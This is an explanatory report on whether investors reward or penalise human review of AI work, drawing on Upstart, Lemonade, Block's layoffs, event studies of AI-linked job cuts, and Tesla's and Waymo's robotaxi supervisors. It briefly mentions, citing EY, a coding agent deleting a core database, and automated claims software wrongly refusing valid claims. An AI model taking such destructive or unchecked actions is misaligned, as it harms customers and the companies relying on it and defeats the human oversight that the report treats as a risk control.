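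### Upstart's automation rate

Upstart runs a lending marketplace in which AI models assess borrowers, and banks and other investors fund most of the loans. Upstart's *Form 10-Q/A* (2026), the amended report for the second quarter of 2026, puts the share of loans "fully automated" at 91%, down from 92% a year earlier. Upstart lists this rate among its key measures and describes it as a driver of its margins. It also included the rate, as "more than 90%", in the standard description of the company in its results for the third quarter of 2025.

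A personal loan counts as fully automated if Upstart requires no human involvement between the borrower's first rate request and the payment of the money. Car loans and home-equity credit lines only need to be automated up to approval, because local rules and outside parties can require a person to act before the money is paid. The definition covers only human involvement that Upstart requires, so work by a partner bank's employee does not necessarily lower the share of loans counted as automated. Upstart excludes its new revolving credit line because borrowers can draw on it repeatedly after a single approval.

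The cost of Upstart's human checks reduces its contribution margin, the share of fee revenue left after the costs of attracting borrowers and of verifying and servicing loans. This margin fell from 58% to 55% over the year because the cost of attracting borrowers rose from about 25% to 29% of fee revenue. Verification and servicing costs fell from 16.3% to 15.1% of fee revenue, even though the automation rate was slightly lower.

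If Upstart eliminated all its verification and servicing costs, its contribution margin would rise from 55% to about 71%. Removing only the human checks must add much less, because that expense line also covers collecting payments, helping borrowers and running the servicing software. Investors cannot tell from the combined figure how much Upstart spends on checking.

Upstart gives no comparable figure for errors. It describes its fraud rates as "at very low levels" but gives no number for them alongside the automation rate. It does report loan performance. Personal loans made between the second quarter of 2023 and the first quarter of 2024, and those made in the fourth quarter of 2024, are likely to return less than their targets, while the company expects the other recent groups to meet theirs. These results matter a great deal to the people who fund the loans, but they reflect both the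 quality of the models and the state of the economy. By Upstart's index, economic conditions in June 2026 were adding about 50% to the risk on an unsecured personal loan.

The closest figure to a cost of errors is in a note about contracts. Upstart may have to buy back a loan or compensate its owner after, for example, identity theft, a breach of lending laws, or a failure to meet the terms of the sale. It paid $22.6 million in such cases in the second quarter of 2026, equal to 43% of its verification and servicing costs that quarter. A year earlier the amount was immaterial. Not all of the $22.6 million is a loss, because borrowers may still repay the loans Upstart bought back. The note also doesn't separate automated loans from those a person checked. Contribution margin includes reviewers' wages but not these payments, so an investor who watches only that measure will miss them.

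### Lemonade's claims costs

On its call, Lemonade listed performance measures including customers, premiums and several loss ratios, but not the share of claims handled without people. It reports the effect of claims automation mainly through a cost ratio. Insurance Journal's *Lemonade Books Q3 Net Loss of $37.5 Million* (2025) defines this ratio as the cost of handling claims divided by gross earned premium, which is the premium for cover already provided, before the reinsurers' share is deducted. According to Insurance Business' *Lemonade reports record Q3 growth and path toward profitability*, the ratio fell from 13% to 7% in three years while the number of claims grew more than 2.5 times. It was 5% by the second quarter of 2026, compared with an industry average that Lemonade puts at about 9%.

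The company told shareholders in 2025 that it had turned claims handling from a variable cost into "a near fixed expense". This is attractive to investors because each new policy brings in premium without adding much to the wage bill. But the average claim also gets less human attention as the company grows. Investors cannot tell from the ratio whether the remaining staff are looking at the right claims.

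Lemonade's investors have a partial check on this, which Upstart's contribution margin does not provide. The gross loss ratio compares claims and the cost of handling them with premiums, and it was 60% in the second quarter of 2026. If Lemonade dismissed claims staff and its software then overpaid customers, the saving would lower this ratio and the overpayments would raise it. Handling claims at 5% of premium instead of 9% saves about $13 million a quarter, which a rise of about 7% in claims payments would cancel.

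The loss ratio reveals only one kind of mistake, however. If the software refused valid claims, the ratio would improve, at least until customers complained, sued or left. The ratio also moves for reasons unrelated to oversight, such as storms and price changes. *Lemonade posts premium growth but still losing money* (Cueto, 2026) reports that premiums grew 34% in the third quarter of 2026 while the gross loss ratio was rising. *Insurtech Lemonade Posts $43.7M Loss for Q3* (Hemenway, 2026) reports that the company's net loss also widened, from $37.5 million to $43.7 million. These figures don't show whether automated claims decisions improved or worsened.

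### What analysts ask

The questions on Lemonade's second-quarter call are a small sample of what investors want to know. Its president, Shai Wininger, first answered three from shareholders, who asked how long growth would keep accelerating, where new car-insurance customers came from, and how the company adapts to new AI models. On AI models, Wininger said that Lemonade tests each new one against the others and can move from evaluation to use "in a matter of hours". He listed higher automation rates and less human intervention among the benefits.

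The first analyst to speak, Jason Helfstein of the investment bank Oppenheimer, asked what the team was most excited about. He then asked whether gross and contribution margins could stay on their current path, because analysts were looking for a 2028 figure "to support valuation". Tommy McJoynt of KBW, another investment bank, asked whether future growth would come more from new customers or larger premiums per customer.

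Three of the six questions were about growth, one was about margins, one about AI models and one about the company's general prospects. Nobody asked how many claims the software gets wrong or who can stop it, even after hearing that a new model can be in use within hours. One call proves little about analysts as a group, and they may raise such matters in private. But the questions fit the view of reviewers as a cost better than as a risk control.

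Tim Bixby, Lemonade's finance chief, told analysts that lower claims-handling costs help gross profit and that he expected the improvement to continue, so they can include savings on claims staff in the forecasts they use to value the company. Daniel Schreiber, the chief executive, asked investors to watch gross profit instead of gross margin. Lemonade may use its lower costs to cut prices and win customers, which would reduce the margin on each policy but increase total gross profit. Customers would then receive part of the saving, and comparing gross margins would understate the company's gain from automation.

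Commentary on Upstart also focuses mainly on growth. Its shares rose strongly after its second-quarter results, and StockStory's *The 5 Most Interesting Analyst Questions From Upstart’s Q2 Earnings Call* (2026) attributes the reaction to more personal loans and better profitability. Revenue beat analysts' forecasts by 2.3%, and adjusted operating profit beat them by 18.7%. The automation rate was one percentage point lower than a year before, but this evidently did not deter investors. The rate had also been about 91% over the first half of the year, so the figure gave them little new information.

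### Buying a service firm to automate it

Casado and Bornstein advised AI founders to "embrace services", for example by selling finished translations rather than translation software. Some private investors instead buy a service firm, keep its customers, and replace part of its staff with AI agents.

Suppose an investor buys an accounting firm for $20 million, or 2.5 times its gross profit. Junior staff prepare the accounts, and senior staff check and sign them. The investor replaces two-thirds of the junior staff with agents, then considers dismissing the senior reviewers too.

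| | At purchase | Agents replace most junior staff | Senior reviewers also leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $20 million | $20 million | $20 million |
| Junior staff | $9 million | $3 million | $3 million |
| Senior reviewers | $3 million | $3 million | $0 |
| Running the agents | $0 | $1 million | $1 million |
| Gross profit | $8 million | $13 million | $16 million |
| Gross margin | 40% | 65% | 80% |
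| Value at 2.5 times gross profit | $20 million | $32.5 million | $40 million |

Automating the preparation accounts for most of the gain and moves the firm's margin from the usual level for a service business into the range for software. Dismissing the reviewers adds another $7.5 million, and more if the next buyer pays a higher multiple for a business that looks like software. An investor who plans to sell the firm within a few years also has less reason to worry about errors that take longer to surface.

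The calculation assumes that clients will pay the same for accounts that no senior accountant has checked. If clients who provide 19% of the revenue leave, gross profit falls back to $13 million. Clients may also be paying partly for the review, in which case the reviewers' wages support the revenue as well as reducing the margin.

A company with one founder and a set of agents is the extreme case, with the highest possible revenue per employee and no one on staff but the founder to check the work. If one person ran the refund shop, checking a year's million refunds at a minute each would take more than eight years of full-time work, and checking a 1% sample would take about a month. Unless a contractor or the customers check the work, an investor in such a company is relying almost entirely on the software and on limits set in advance.

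### When a human check supports the price

A law that requires human reviewers can remove the lower valuation that comes with employing them. Casado and Bornstein expected regulators in the US, the EU and elsewhere to demand human oversight. If a law made both invoice companies employ 100 reviewers, Alder's gross margin would fall to match Birch's at 55%, and investors would no longer have that reason to pay less for Birch. Both companies could also raise their prices to recover some of the cost, since neither could undercut the other by dismissing its reviewers.

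Human approval can also protect a company from competitors. a16z's *Avoiding Death on the Yellow Brick Road* considers where start-ups can survive competition from Anthropic and OpenAI. It points to work that requires gathering information from several systems and getting several people to approve it at different stages, which the large AI companies' general products do not handle well. a16z, a venture investor, is treating human approval here as something that adds to a business's value. But the approvers usually work for the customer, so the start-up sells the software that organises the approvals without paying the approvers' wages. The argument is therefore not evidence that investors would accept a lower margin to fund reviewers at the start-up itself.

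A buyer of a whole company can look much more closely than a shareholder. During due diligence, the inspection that precedes a purchase, the buyer can ask for samples of the agent's decisions, records of how often reviewers overruled it, and a history of compensation paid. A buyer who inspected Alder and Birch would find Alder's $12 million of losses and Birch's $3 million. If the buyer applied the same multiple to each company's profit after errors, it would pay slightly more for Birch.

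Upstart's contracts with its loan buyers require it to buy back a loan or compensate them if its automated checks missed a stolen identity. Without these terms, Upstart would bear little of the loss, because it was left with only 8% of its loans by value in the first half of 2026. Institutional investors bought 61%, and lending partners kept or bought 31%. The buyers do not pay for human reviewers or require them, but by returning part of the loss to Upstart, the contracts give it a financial reason to check identities well, whether it uses people or software.

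This protection is limited by Upstart's ability to pay. Banks and investors held $17.0 billion of its loans at the end of June 2026, which is the most it could owe under these terms. Its assets exceeded its debts by $797 million. Upstart would owe the full amount only if nearly every loan breached the terms, which is very unlikely, but a fault in one automated check could affect many loans at once. Other people would bear whatever the company could not pay, as with the refund shop's $400 million disaster.

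EY recommends counting the costs of oversight and failure from the start. It divides the cost of an AI agent into seven parts: usage fees, subscriptions, computing infrastructure, governance, organisational change, expected failure and recovery, and possible future taxes on agents. Human review falls under governance and organisational change. According to EY, most companies count only the first three parts when they decide whether to invest, so they leave out the cost of reviewers and of the errors reviewers would catch.

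An analyst who counts the cost of reviewers but not the cost of failures will conclude that oversight lowers a company's value. This mistake is easy to make because, EY finds, the cost of failure appears in no budget until an incident happens. EY wrote its guidance for companies planning their own spending, and it sells advice on the subject. The guidance doesn't estimate how much failures cost, which is the number an analyst would need most.

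EY regards the worst failures, such as a coding agent deleting a core database, as "too catastrophic to price". It tells companies to prevent them by requiring human approval for irreversible actions and setting hard limits on what the agent can change.

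## Do share prices rise when companies replace staff with AI?

In the accounting-firm example, the firm became more valuable when agents replaced its junior staff, and again when the senior reviewers left. If stock-market investors value companies the same way, a company's shares should rise when it announces that AI will do its employees' work. Block's shares rose after such an announcement in February 2026, but the average reaction across a larger set of announcements was close to zero.

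### Block cuts 40% of its staff

Block is the US financial technology company behind the payment services Square and Cash App. On 26 February 2026, it announced more than 4,000 job cuts, which would reduce its staff from over 10,000 to just under 6,000. *Block CEO Jack Dorsey lays off nearly half of his staff* (Angelo, 2026) reports that Jack Dorsey, Block's founder and chief executive, tied the cuts directly to AI tools, which he said worked best with "smaller and flatter teams". He also told shareholders that most companies would make similar changes within a year.

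Block's shares rose by as much as 25% on the news, according to Axios' *Dorsey's radical workforce reset may embolden CEOs*. On Friday, the first full day of trading after the announcement, they rose almost 17%, according to Brady (2026) in *3 questions every CEO needs to ask*. The Friday figure is the better guide to what investors as a whole thought, because the 25% was a peak.

A move of that size is unlikely to be due to chance. Even if the whole market had risen 1% that day, and Block's shares usually moved twice as much as the market, the abnormal return would still have been about 15%. Investors clearly welcomed something in the announcement, but it is much harder to say how much of the rise came from replacing people with AI.

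Dorsey opened the company's fourth-quarter letter to shareholders with the job cuts, so investors learned about them together with the results. Gross profit had risen 24% in a year to $2.87 billion (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Adjusted operating income rose 46% to $588 million, and Block forecast gross profit of $12.2 billion for 2026, 18% more than in 2025, according to a results summary on earningsbeat.pages.dev. The day's abnormal return reflects both the layoffs and these numbers, though SiliconANGLE may well be right that investors were paying attention to the layoffs and not to the numbers.

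The forecast and the job cuts also depend on each other. Brady reports that Dorsey was aiming for more than $2 million of gross profit per employee, compared with about $500,000 from 2019 to 2024. Dividing the $12.2 billion forecast by 6,000 employees gives almost exactly $2 million. The figure was already about $1 million in 2025, and cutting the staff to 6,000 would have raised it to about $1.7 million with no growth. Most of the improvement therefore comes from dividing gross profit by fewer employees, provided that the remaining staff can keep the business running. Block implied that they could by forecasting 18% growth alongside the cuts.

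Investors could also welcome the cuts for reasons unrelated to AI. Dorsey acknowledged that Block had hired too many people during the Covid pandemic, though Brady reports a later remark that the company had dealt with this two years earlier. Bloomberg's *Jack Dorsey’s Block Slashes Nearly Half Its Staff in AI Bet* (2026) reports that Block had been restructuring since 2024, with repeated job cuts, while its shares lagged. If Block still had more people than it needed, dismissing them would have saved money even without new software.

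The company itself gives AI more weight. Amrita Ahuja, Block's finance chief and chief operating officer, told Estrada (2026) that new tools, including the in-house system "goose", had given the company's leaders confidence that smaller teams could handle large pieces of work. The economist Anton Korinek told Angelo that the effects of AI on jobs had been ambiguous in 2025 but that its capabilities had advanced rapidly in the months before the announcement. So Dorsey's explanation is plausible, even if it is incomplete.

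Block's low share price made the percentage gain larger. According to Axios, the shares had fallen more than 16% in a year and 76% in five years. A 17% rise brought them to about 28% of their price five years earlier. At that earlier price, the same gain in dollars per share would have been about 4%. Axios adds that Dorsey faced pressure to act because of this decline, but he said Block's financial results were not the reason for the layoffs.

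### What happened to 23 other announcements

The news channel CNBC looked at 23 companies in the S&P 500 that had explicitly linked layoffs to AI. The Taiwanese site TechNews' *「AI 降本」淪票房毒藥* (2026) reports that 56% of the companies' share prices fell after their announcements, by an average of 25%. That average covers only the companies whose shares fell, and it does not measure their immediate losses.

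Market Briefs' *Most S&P 500 Companies That Cut Jobs For AI* (2026) reports that 13 of the 23 companies were trading below their price on the day they announced the cuts, as of 15 May 2026. Those 13 had fallen by an average of 25%, a figure that leaves out the other ten. If the ten had been flat on average, the average fall for all 23 would be about 14%. If they had gained an average of 32.5%, the average change for all 23 would be zero.

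The period also differs by company, because it runs from each company's announcement date to 15 May. Salesforce, which sells business software, announced its cuts in September 2025, so its figure covers more than eight months. Nike's covers about four. Over periods this long, a company's share price reflects several sets of results and much unrelated news. Nike and other companies were also dealing with US tariffs, which Market Briefs lists among the pressures on profit margins.

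Thirteen falls out of 23 is also close to what chance would produce. If each share were equally likely to rise or fall, at least 13 of the 23 would fall about one time in three.

Market Briefs mentions no benchmark, and including one could change the result in either direction. The market had been reaching record highs, so some of the ten companies whose shares did not fall had probably done worse than the market. But a comparison with similar companies might make some of the falls look less severe. Salesforce's shares, for example, fell about 32% while investors were worried that AI agents would reduce demand for business software in general. That worry could have affected Salesforce whether or not it dismissed anyone.

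The CNBC figures are therefore decent evidence that a company cannot count on a lasting rise in its share price after blaming job cuts on AI, but we can learn little from them about how investors reacted to the cuts themselves.

### The average reaction

Mark Ma, who studies how technology changes business, and his colleagues came closer to answering that question with a larger sample. In Fortune's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026), Ma describes their analysis of hundreds of AI investments and layoff announcements by US public companies over five years. The average share-price reaction to the AI-related layoffs was close to zero. In more than half of the cases, the reaction was negative or close to zero. Ma names Block as one of the exceptions.

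Axios suggested that Wall Street's response to Block would give other chief executives permission, or even an incentive, to do the same. Going by Ma's figures, most of those who did so to raise their share price would be disappointed. The article doesn't give a margin of error or the number of days over which the researchers measured returns, so we cannot tell whether they could have missed a modest average gain or loss.

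Ma thinks the weak reaction reflects hidden costs. The researchers read millions of employee reviews on the website Glassdoor and found that comments about AI were much more negative than the reviews in general. Companies whose employees felt better about AI also tended to be more productive. This is a correlation, however, and people may feel better about AI at companies that are already doing well. Ma argues that layoffs make the remaining staff fear for their jobs, which makes them less willing to use AI well. This view fits a finding by the research firm Gartner, cited by TechNews, that layoffs do not improve the return on AI investment.

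Other explanations fit an average of zero just as well. Investors may have expected many of the cuts and already included the savings in the price. Some may also see layoffs as a sign of weak sales, which would offset the appeal of a lower wage bill. Market Briefs reports that Daniel Keum of Columbia Business School points to competition. If every company in an industry uses AI to cut costs, none gains an advantage, and customers may receive most of the savings through lower prices.

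Some announcements may also have little to do with AI. *AI Layoffs Already Have Surpassed Last Year's Total* (Moadel, 2026) reports that Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed employees find new work, had linked more than 87,000 US layoffs to AI in the first five months of 2026, already more than in all of 2025. But *If AI is roiling the job market, the data isn't showing it* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes a Yale Budget Lab report that found no sign of such disruption in the employment data and raised the question of "AI-washing", or using AI as an excuse for ordinary layoffs. Angelo cites Oxford Economics research that attributed many of the layoffs chief executives blamed on AI to earlier overhiring.

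AI-washing makes the average share-price reaction hard to interpret. A company with falling sales has an incentive to say that it is becoming more efficient. If investors see through this, its shares may fall for reasons unrelated to replacing staff. When a sample mixes such companies with ones where AI really took over the work, the average reaction could be zero even if investors consistently welcomed real automation.

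An average near zero doesn't clearly support either view of reviewers, because it could also arise if investors expected lower wages to raise profits and unchecked errors to cause equally large losses. Ma's explanation is about employee morale and doesn't depend on whether anyone checked the AI's work.

### The sell-off of February 2026

Gong's study covers an episode three days before Block's announcement, when investors marked down companies whose employees do work that AI might take over. Investors were reacting to news that AI agents could modernise old software, not to job cuts at those companies.

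Gong compared 31 companies in three groups. Eight, including IBM and the consulting firm Accenture, earn money from maintaining or replacing old systems. Sixteen are banks, insurers and payment companies that probably still depend on such systems. The last seven are software and infrastructure companies, including Microsoft and Amazon, which Gong used as the benchmark instead of the whole market. Gong expected the first group to lose revenue and thought the financial companies might benefit because upgrading their systems would become cheaper.

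| Trading days counted around 24 February 2026 | Vendors (8 companies) | Financial companies (16 companies) |
|---|---|---|
| From the day before to the day after | −6.39% | −2.61% |
| From the day itself to the day after | −0.92% | +0.26% |
| From three days before to three days after | −7.63% | −4.80% |

The vendors did worst in every window, as Gong predicted. But the financial companies also fell in two of the three windows, and gained only slightly in the third, which leaves out 23 February. If investors had been thinking mainly about cheaper upgrades, these shares should have risen relative to the benchmark.

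A second piece of news on 23 February helps explain why they didn't. Citrini Research had published a fictional account of 2028 in which AI causes mass unemployment and a stock-market crash. PYMNTS's *AI Disruption Debate Roils Markets and Refocuses Risk* says the account presented business software firms and payment networks as vulnerable to AI agents. It spread widely, and Entrepreneur's *The Dow Dropped 800 Points* reports that IBM fell 13%, its worst day since 2000, while American Express and several software firms also fell sharply. Investors were also worried about trade policy.

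IBM is one of Gong's eight vendors, and American Express is one of the sixteen financial companies. A 13% fall in one of eight companies lowers the group's average by about 1.6 percentage points. The abnormal returns therefore combine the news about old software with a general fear of what AI might do to the economy, and daily prices cannot separate the two. Intraday prices might help if the two stories reached investors at different hours.

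Gong also compared vendors' returns with those of other companies, controlling for how often each company's filings mention old systems and whether it is a financial company. Vendors' returns were 2.6 percentage points lower, with a standard error of 1.3 points. Chance would produce a difference at least that large about 6% of the time if the companies' returns were independent, which they were not. The number of mentions of old systems had no clear effect.

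Results for other dates were less consistent. On 5 March, when Anthropic published research on AI and jobs, the vendors' average abnormal return was almost zero and the financial companies lost 3.1%. Gong suggests that investors had begun to worry about companies that would have to reorganise their work. That is possible, but Gong proposed it after seeing the result. Gong calls the whole exercise an exploratory illustration.

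At most, the study suggests that investors penalise companies whose sales depend on human work that AI could do. That would tend to encourage automation, but the shares fell because these companies might lose revenue. No company had removed a human check, so the falls don't show how much investors value one.

Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, avoid the problem of choosing an announcement date by measuring how each company's shares moved with growth in AI use. They combined the results with data on the occupations that each industry employs. When AI use grew, shares did better where jobs involved communicating with and persuading people, and less well where jobs involved analysis or controlling operations. Checking a loan application and writing the loan report are both closer to the second kind of work, and the occupational data do not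 separate them.

### Which employees left?

Two companies in Market Briefs' account said whose jobs they were cutting. Salesforce dismissed 4,000 people from customer support and said its AI agents had replaced some of its support engineers. Nike cut nearly 800 jobs at its US distribution centres and cited automation. By mid-May, Nike's shares were down about 35%, slightly more than Salesforce's. Most of the people who left had been doing the work themselves rather than checking a machine's output, so neither announcement tests what investors think about human reviewers.

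The distinction is less clear in customer support than in a warehouse. When an AI agent gives a customer the wrong answer, someone on the support team usually has to take over the conversation. A company that lays off support staff may therefore lose some of the people who would have noticed the agent's errors, even if "review" was never in their job titles.

Dorsey explained Block's cuts in terms of tools and team size, and Brady asks who kept their jobs and whether they are mostly technical people. The answer matters because a company can lose staff and still gain oversight, so investors can't judge the change in oversight from the number of job cuts. Borri and colleagues cite research showing that AI coding agents shift programmers' effort from writing software to supervising it. Suppose 10,000 employees each spend 10% of their time checking work, the equivalent of 1,000 full-time reviewers.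 If the company keeps 6,000 of them and they spend 30% of their time checking AI output, it has the equivalent of 1,800. But if the agents also triple the amount of work produced, each piece gets 40% less checking than before.

Even an announcement that identified the reviewers would be hard to interpret if other people left at the same time. Suppose a company worth $30 billion dismisses 4,000 people, 400 of them reviewers. Each dismissed employee costs $200,000 a year, and investors value the company at 10 times its annual profit. They expect errors to cost the company an extra $150 million a year without the reviewers.

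| | Change in yearly profit | Change in company value | Effect on share price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages saved on 3,600 other employees | +$720 million | +$7.2 billion | +24.0% |
| Wages saved on 400 reviewers | +$80 million | +$0.8 billion | +2.7% |
| Extra errors without the reviewers | −$150 million | −$1.5 billion | −5.0% |
| Total | +$650 million | +$6.5 billion | +21.7% |

Investors in this example value the reviewers at nearly twice their wages, and dismissing them lowers the company's value by $700 million. The shares still rise by 21.7%. They would have risen by 24% if the company had kept its reviewers, but nobody can observe that larger rise because the company dismissed them.

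## What do robotaxi companies show about the value of removing human supervisors?

Robotaxis, taxis that drive themselves, come closer than mass layoffs to a clean test of how investors value human supervisors. When a company dismisses 400 reviewers along with 3,600 other people, nobody can tell what investors thought of the reviewers. Supervising a robotaxi is a separate job, so a company can remove the supervisor without changing the rest of the business, and it usually announces the removal on a known date. If the car later hits somebody, the crash happens on a public street, and US companies have to report serious crashes to NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator.

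### From the driver's seat to a remote desk

A safety driver sits behind the wheel and can brake or steer at once. A monitor in the passenger seat also watches the road but can usually do little more than stop the car. Both provide live supervision. A remote assistant works in an office and looks after many cars, mostly by giving guidance when a car's software requests it, such as whether to drive around a parked lorry. The car still steers and brakes itself. A remote assistant can help a stuck car but can't react in time to a child who runs into the road. Some companies also have remote operators who can drive a car slowly.

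The cost of a supervisor per mile is:

cost per mile = w / (n × v)

Here w is the hourly cost of one worker, n is the number of cars each worker looks after, and v is the number of miles a car covers in an hour of service. Suppose a worker costs $30 an hour and a car averages 15 miles an hour, including time spent waiting for passengers.

| Cars per worker | Cost of supervision per mile |
|---|---|
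| 1 (somebody in every car) | $2.00 |
| 5 | $0.40 |
| 20 | $0.10 |
| 40 | $0.05 |
| 100 | $0.02 |

Raising the number of cars per worker from one to 20 saves $1.90 a mile, and raising it from 20 to 100 saves only another 8 cents. A company therefore has a much stronger financial reason to take people out of its cars than to cut its remote staff.

A company also needs enough of those staff to handle requests from many cars at once. If each car requests help once an hour and an answer takes one minute, a worker could in theory serve 60 cars, but only if the requests never overlap. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many cars belonging to Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, requested confirmation at dark traffic lights at the same time. The requests piled up, and some stopped cars blocked the road.

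### Tesla takes out its monitors

Tesla is the best place to look for a share-price reaction, because much of its value rests on hopes for self-driving. It opened its robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, on 22 June 2025. Each car had an employee in the front passenger seat to monitor safety, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Shares Jump Most in Two Months on Robotaxi Rollout* (2025). Dow Jones figures on the trading site iTiger show that the shares rose 8.2% the next day and fell 2.4% the day after.

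On 14 December 2025, Musk said that Tesla was testing cars with nobody inside. The shares rose by as much as 4.9% the next day, according to Reuters' *Tesla shares jump as Musk confirms driverless robotaxi testing* (2025). Seth Goldstein, a Morningstar analyst, told Reuters that the news matched expectations but that the market was "cheering the progress".

Tesla then began offering public rides without a monitor on 22 January 2026. The table compares that day with the service's earlier launch, using closing prices and assuming that Tesla's shares usually move twice as much as the market (a β of 2).

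| Trading day | News | Tesla's shares | Market | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 June 2025 | Rides had begun, with a monitor in every car | +8.2% | +1.0% | +6.2% |
| 22 January 2026 | Some rides began without a monitor | +4.15% | +0.9% | +2.35% |

The June market figure is the S&P 500's gain, from Lincoln Daily News' *How major US stock indexes fared Monday, 6/23/2025* (2025). The January figure is the gain of a fund of very large US growth companies, from *Stock Market Update* (2026), which also gives Tesla's closing price.

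Tesla's shares rose more when its robotaxi service opened with supervisors than when the company removed some of them in January. The opening was bigger news, and investors had already been waiting months for the removal, so the difference doesn't show that they liked having supervisors. Bloomberg News' *Tesla Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Drivers Start in Austin* (2026) notes that Musk had repeatedly promised the removal would happen before the end of 2025.

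Omotosho (2026), in *Why Tesla (TSLA) Stock Is Up Today*, instead attributes the January rise to relief over trade after the US president dropped tariffs linked to Greenland. But Bloomberg News reports that Tesla reached its daily high after Musk's post, and that the ride-hailing companies Uber and Lyft fell more than 3% before recovering some of the loss. Relief over tariffs would not have hurt Uber and Lyft, so some investors were probably reacting to the robotaxis. The size of that reaction is much less certain. If Tesla's abnormal return has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points a day, chance alone produces a move of at least 2.35% in either direction on more than two days in five.

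If the 2.35% rise was real, it added roughly $35 billion to Tesla's value, which was about $1.5 trillion. Savings on the monitors' wages cannot explain that. Molla's *Elon Musk says Tesla Robotaxis are operating without drivers, sending stock higher* puts the Austin fleet at about 50 cars. Staffing all of them around the clock at $30 an hour would cost about $13 million a year. At 20 times yearly profit, saving that money would add about $260 million to Tesla's value, less than 1% of the rise. Investors must have been paying for what they inferred about the technology from the monitors' removal. A robotaxi that always needs an employee on board has no cost advantage over a taxi, but if Tesla can run 50 cars without monitors, it may one day run a million without them.

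Tesla had barely reduced supervision when the shares rose. Molla cites an estimate by Ethan McKenna, who runs the website Robotaxi Tracker, that two or three of the cars had no monitor. ArenaEV's *Tesla stock jumps on "Driverless" claims, but video reveals a different story* (2026) describes video of a second Tesla closely following each of those cars, apparently carrying the monitor. That arrangement costs more than a monitor in the passenger seat. According to Electrek's *Tesla’s ‘unsupervised’ Robotaxis vanish a week after pre-earnings announcement* (2026), no rider reported getting an unsupervised ride in the week after the announcement. One enthusiast travelled to Austin and took 42 rides, all with a monitor.

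In July 2026, Tesla told investors that its cars had driven more than 380,000 miles unsupervised with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). Leaving aside who decides which incidents are notable, a clean record over that distance shows with 95% confidence only that they happen less than once every 127,000 miles or so. It gives almost no information about fatal crashes, since Americans drive roughly 80 million miles for each road death.

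Bonk (2026) reports in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* that Tesla's whole Austin fleet appeared to be running without monitors by 20 August. For one week in October, Tesla's robotaxis drove more miles in Austin than Waymo's, but Lambert (2026) notes in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* that Waymo was still driving seven times as many miles nationally.

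Ehsan (2026), in *Tesla Just Started Taking Orders for a Car With No Steering Wheel*, reports that Tesla began taking orders for the car in November, during a federal safety investigation. Nobody in such a car can act as a safety driver. Ten days later, the pseudonymous newsletter writer Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, found that Tesla's robotaxi crashes in NHTSA's latest data had risen faster than the miles driven. Remote operators had also intervened five times, which makes Motorhead doubt that the cars are as independent as Tesla says. Motorhead is a persistent critic of Tesla, but the crash reports come from the company.

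### What analysts thought the removal was worth

Analysts published large estimates of what self-driving is worth, but none isolated the value of removing the human monitor. Just before Tesla's robotaxi launch, Dan Ives of the investment firm Wedbush predicted that robotaxis could take the company to $2 trillion by the end of 2026, almost double its value at the time. Confino (2025), in *Tech bull Dan Ives predicts Tesla’s robotaxi launch will catapult the company*, also reports that the investment firm Baird had just lowered its rating of Tesla because expectations for the speed of the rollout were "a bit too optimistic".

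In January 2026, Dan Ives of Wedbush described Tesla's removal of safety drivers as a tipping point and put the value of autonomy at up to $1 trillion. Molla, in *Wedbush’s Dan Ives predicts Tesla FSD penetration will rise*, objects that Ives treated success as inevitable and said little about regulation, demand or how the cars performed on real roads. Asianet Newsable's *Tesla’s Fully Autonomous Robotaxi Is Finally Here* reports that the fund manager Gary Black called the removal a key positive catalyst.

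In December 2025, Morgan Stanley analyst Andrew Percoco set a price target of $425 a share for Tesla, of which the car business accounted for $55 and software and network services for $145, according to the finance site Parameter. His optimistic case was $860. *Morgan Stanley Hands Tesla Stock A New Rating* (2025) says this case required Tesla to expand its robotaxis to more places "without the safety driver", release unsupervised driving for customers' own cars, and produce humanoid robots in volume. His pessimistic case was $145 and assumed, among other things, that regulators would slow the robotaxi fleet's growth.

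The bank updated these figures in April 2026, three months after the first rides without monitors.

| Morgan Stanley's estimate per share | December 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic case | $860 | $826 |
| Central case | $425 | $415 |
| Pessimistic case | $145 | $131 |

Miami Herald's *Morgan Stanley says Tesla stock upside looks limited after earnings* (2026) attributes the bank's caution about Tesla to higher spending and a robotaxi rollout that was much slower than expected. Tesla's shares were trading at $375–380, about 16% below their close on 22 January, so the gain from that day was gone. Removing monitors from a few cars evidently did little for the bank's valuation of Tesla when the rest of the fleet was slow to follow.

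Analysts can read the hiring of supervisors as good news, even though supervisors add to a company's costs. According to the brokerage site Longport, Morgan Stanley took rising recruitment of AI safety operators in north Austin as a sign that Tesla was preparing to expand.

### Waymo keeps its remote staff

Waymo launched its taxi service around Phoenix in December 2018 with safety drivers, and opened rides without them to the general public there in October 2020. Investors had therefore seen more than five years of driverless service by February 2026, when a $16 billion funding round valued Waymo at $126 billion (Hong, 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*). The Alphabet division that contains Waymo had revenue of $372 million in the third quarter and lost $2.05 billion. Even if all of that revenue came from Waymo, investors were valuing it at about 85 times annualized revenue,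 which means they were paying for a much larger business than the current one. Waymo has 4,000 cars and plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*).

That business still depends on people. In February 2026, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told a US Senate committee that the company's remote assistants give the cars guidance but never drive them, and that some of the assistants work in the Philippines. Waymo then told Senator Edward Markey that about 70 assistants were on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars.

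At the illustrative $30 an hour, staffing 70 remote-assistance desks around the clock would cost about $18 million a year, and probably less, since wages in the Philippines are lower. Putting a safety driver in all 3,000 cars around the clock would cost about $790 million. Waymo has already made this larger saving by removing safety drivers. Investors have little reason to press it to dismiss its remote assistants too, because that would save an amount equal to about 0.2% of the division's annual losses at the current rate and leave the cars without human help when they are unsure what to do.

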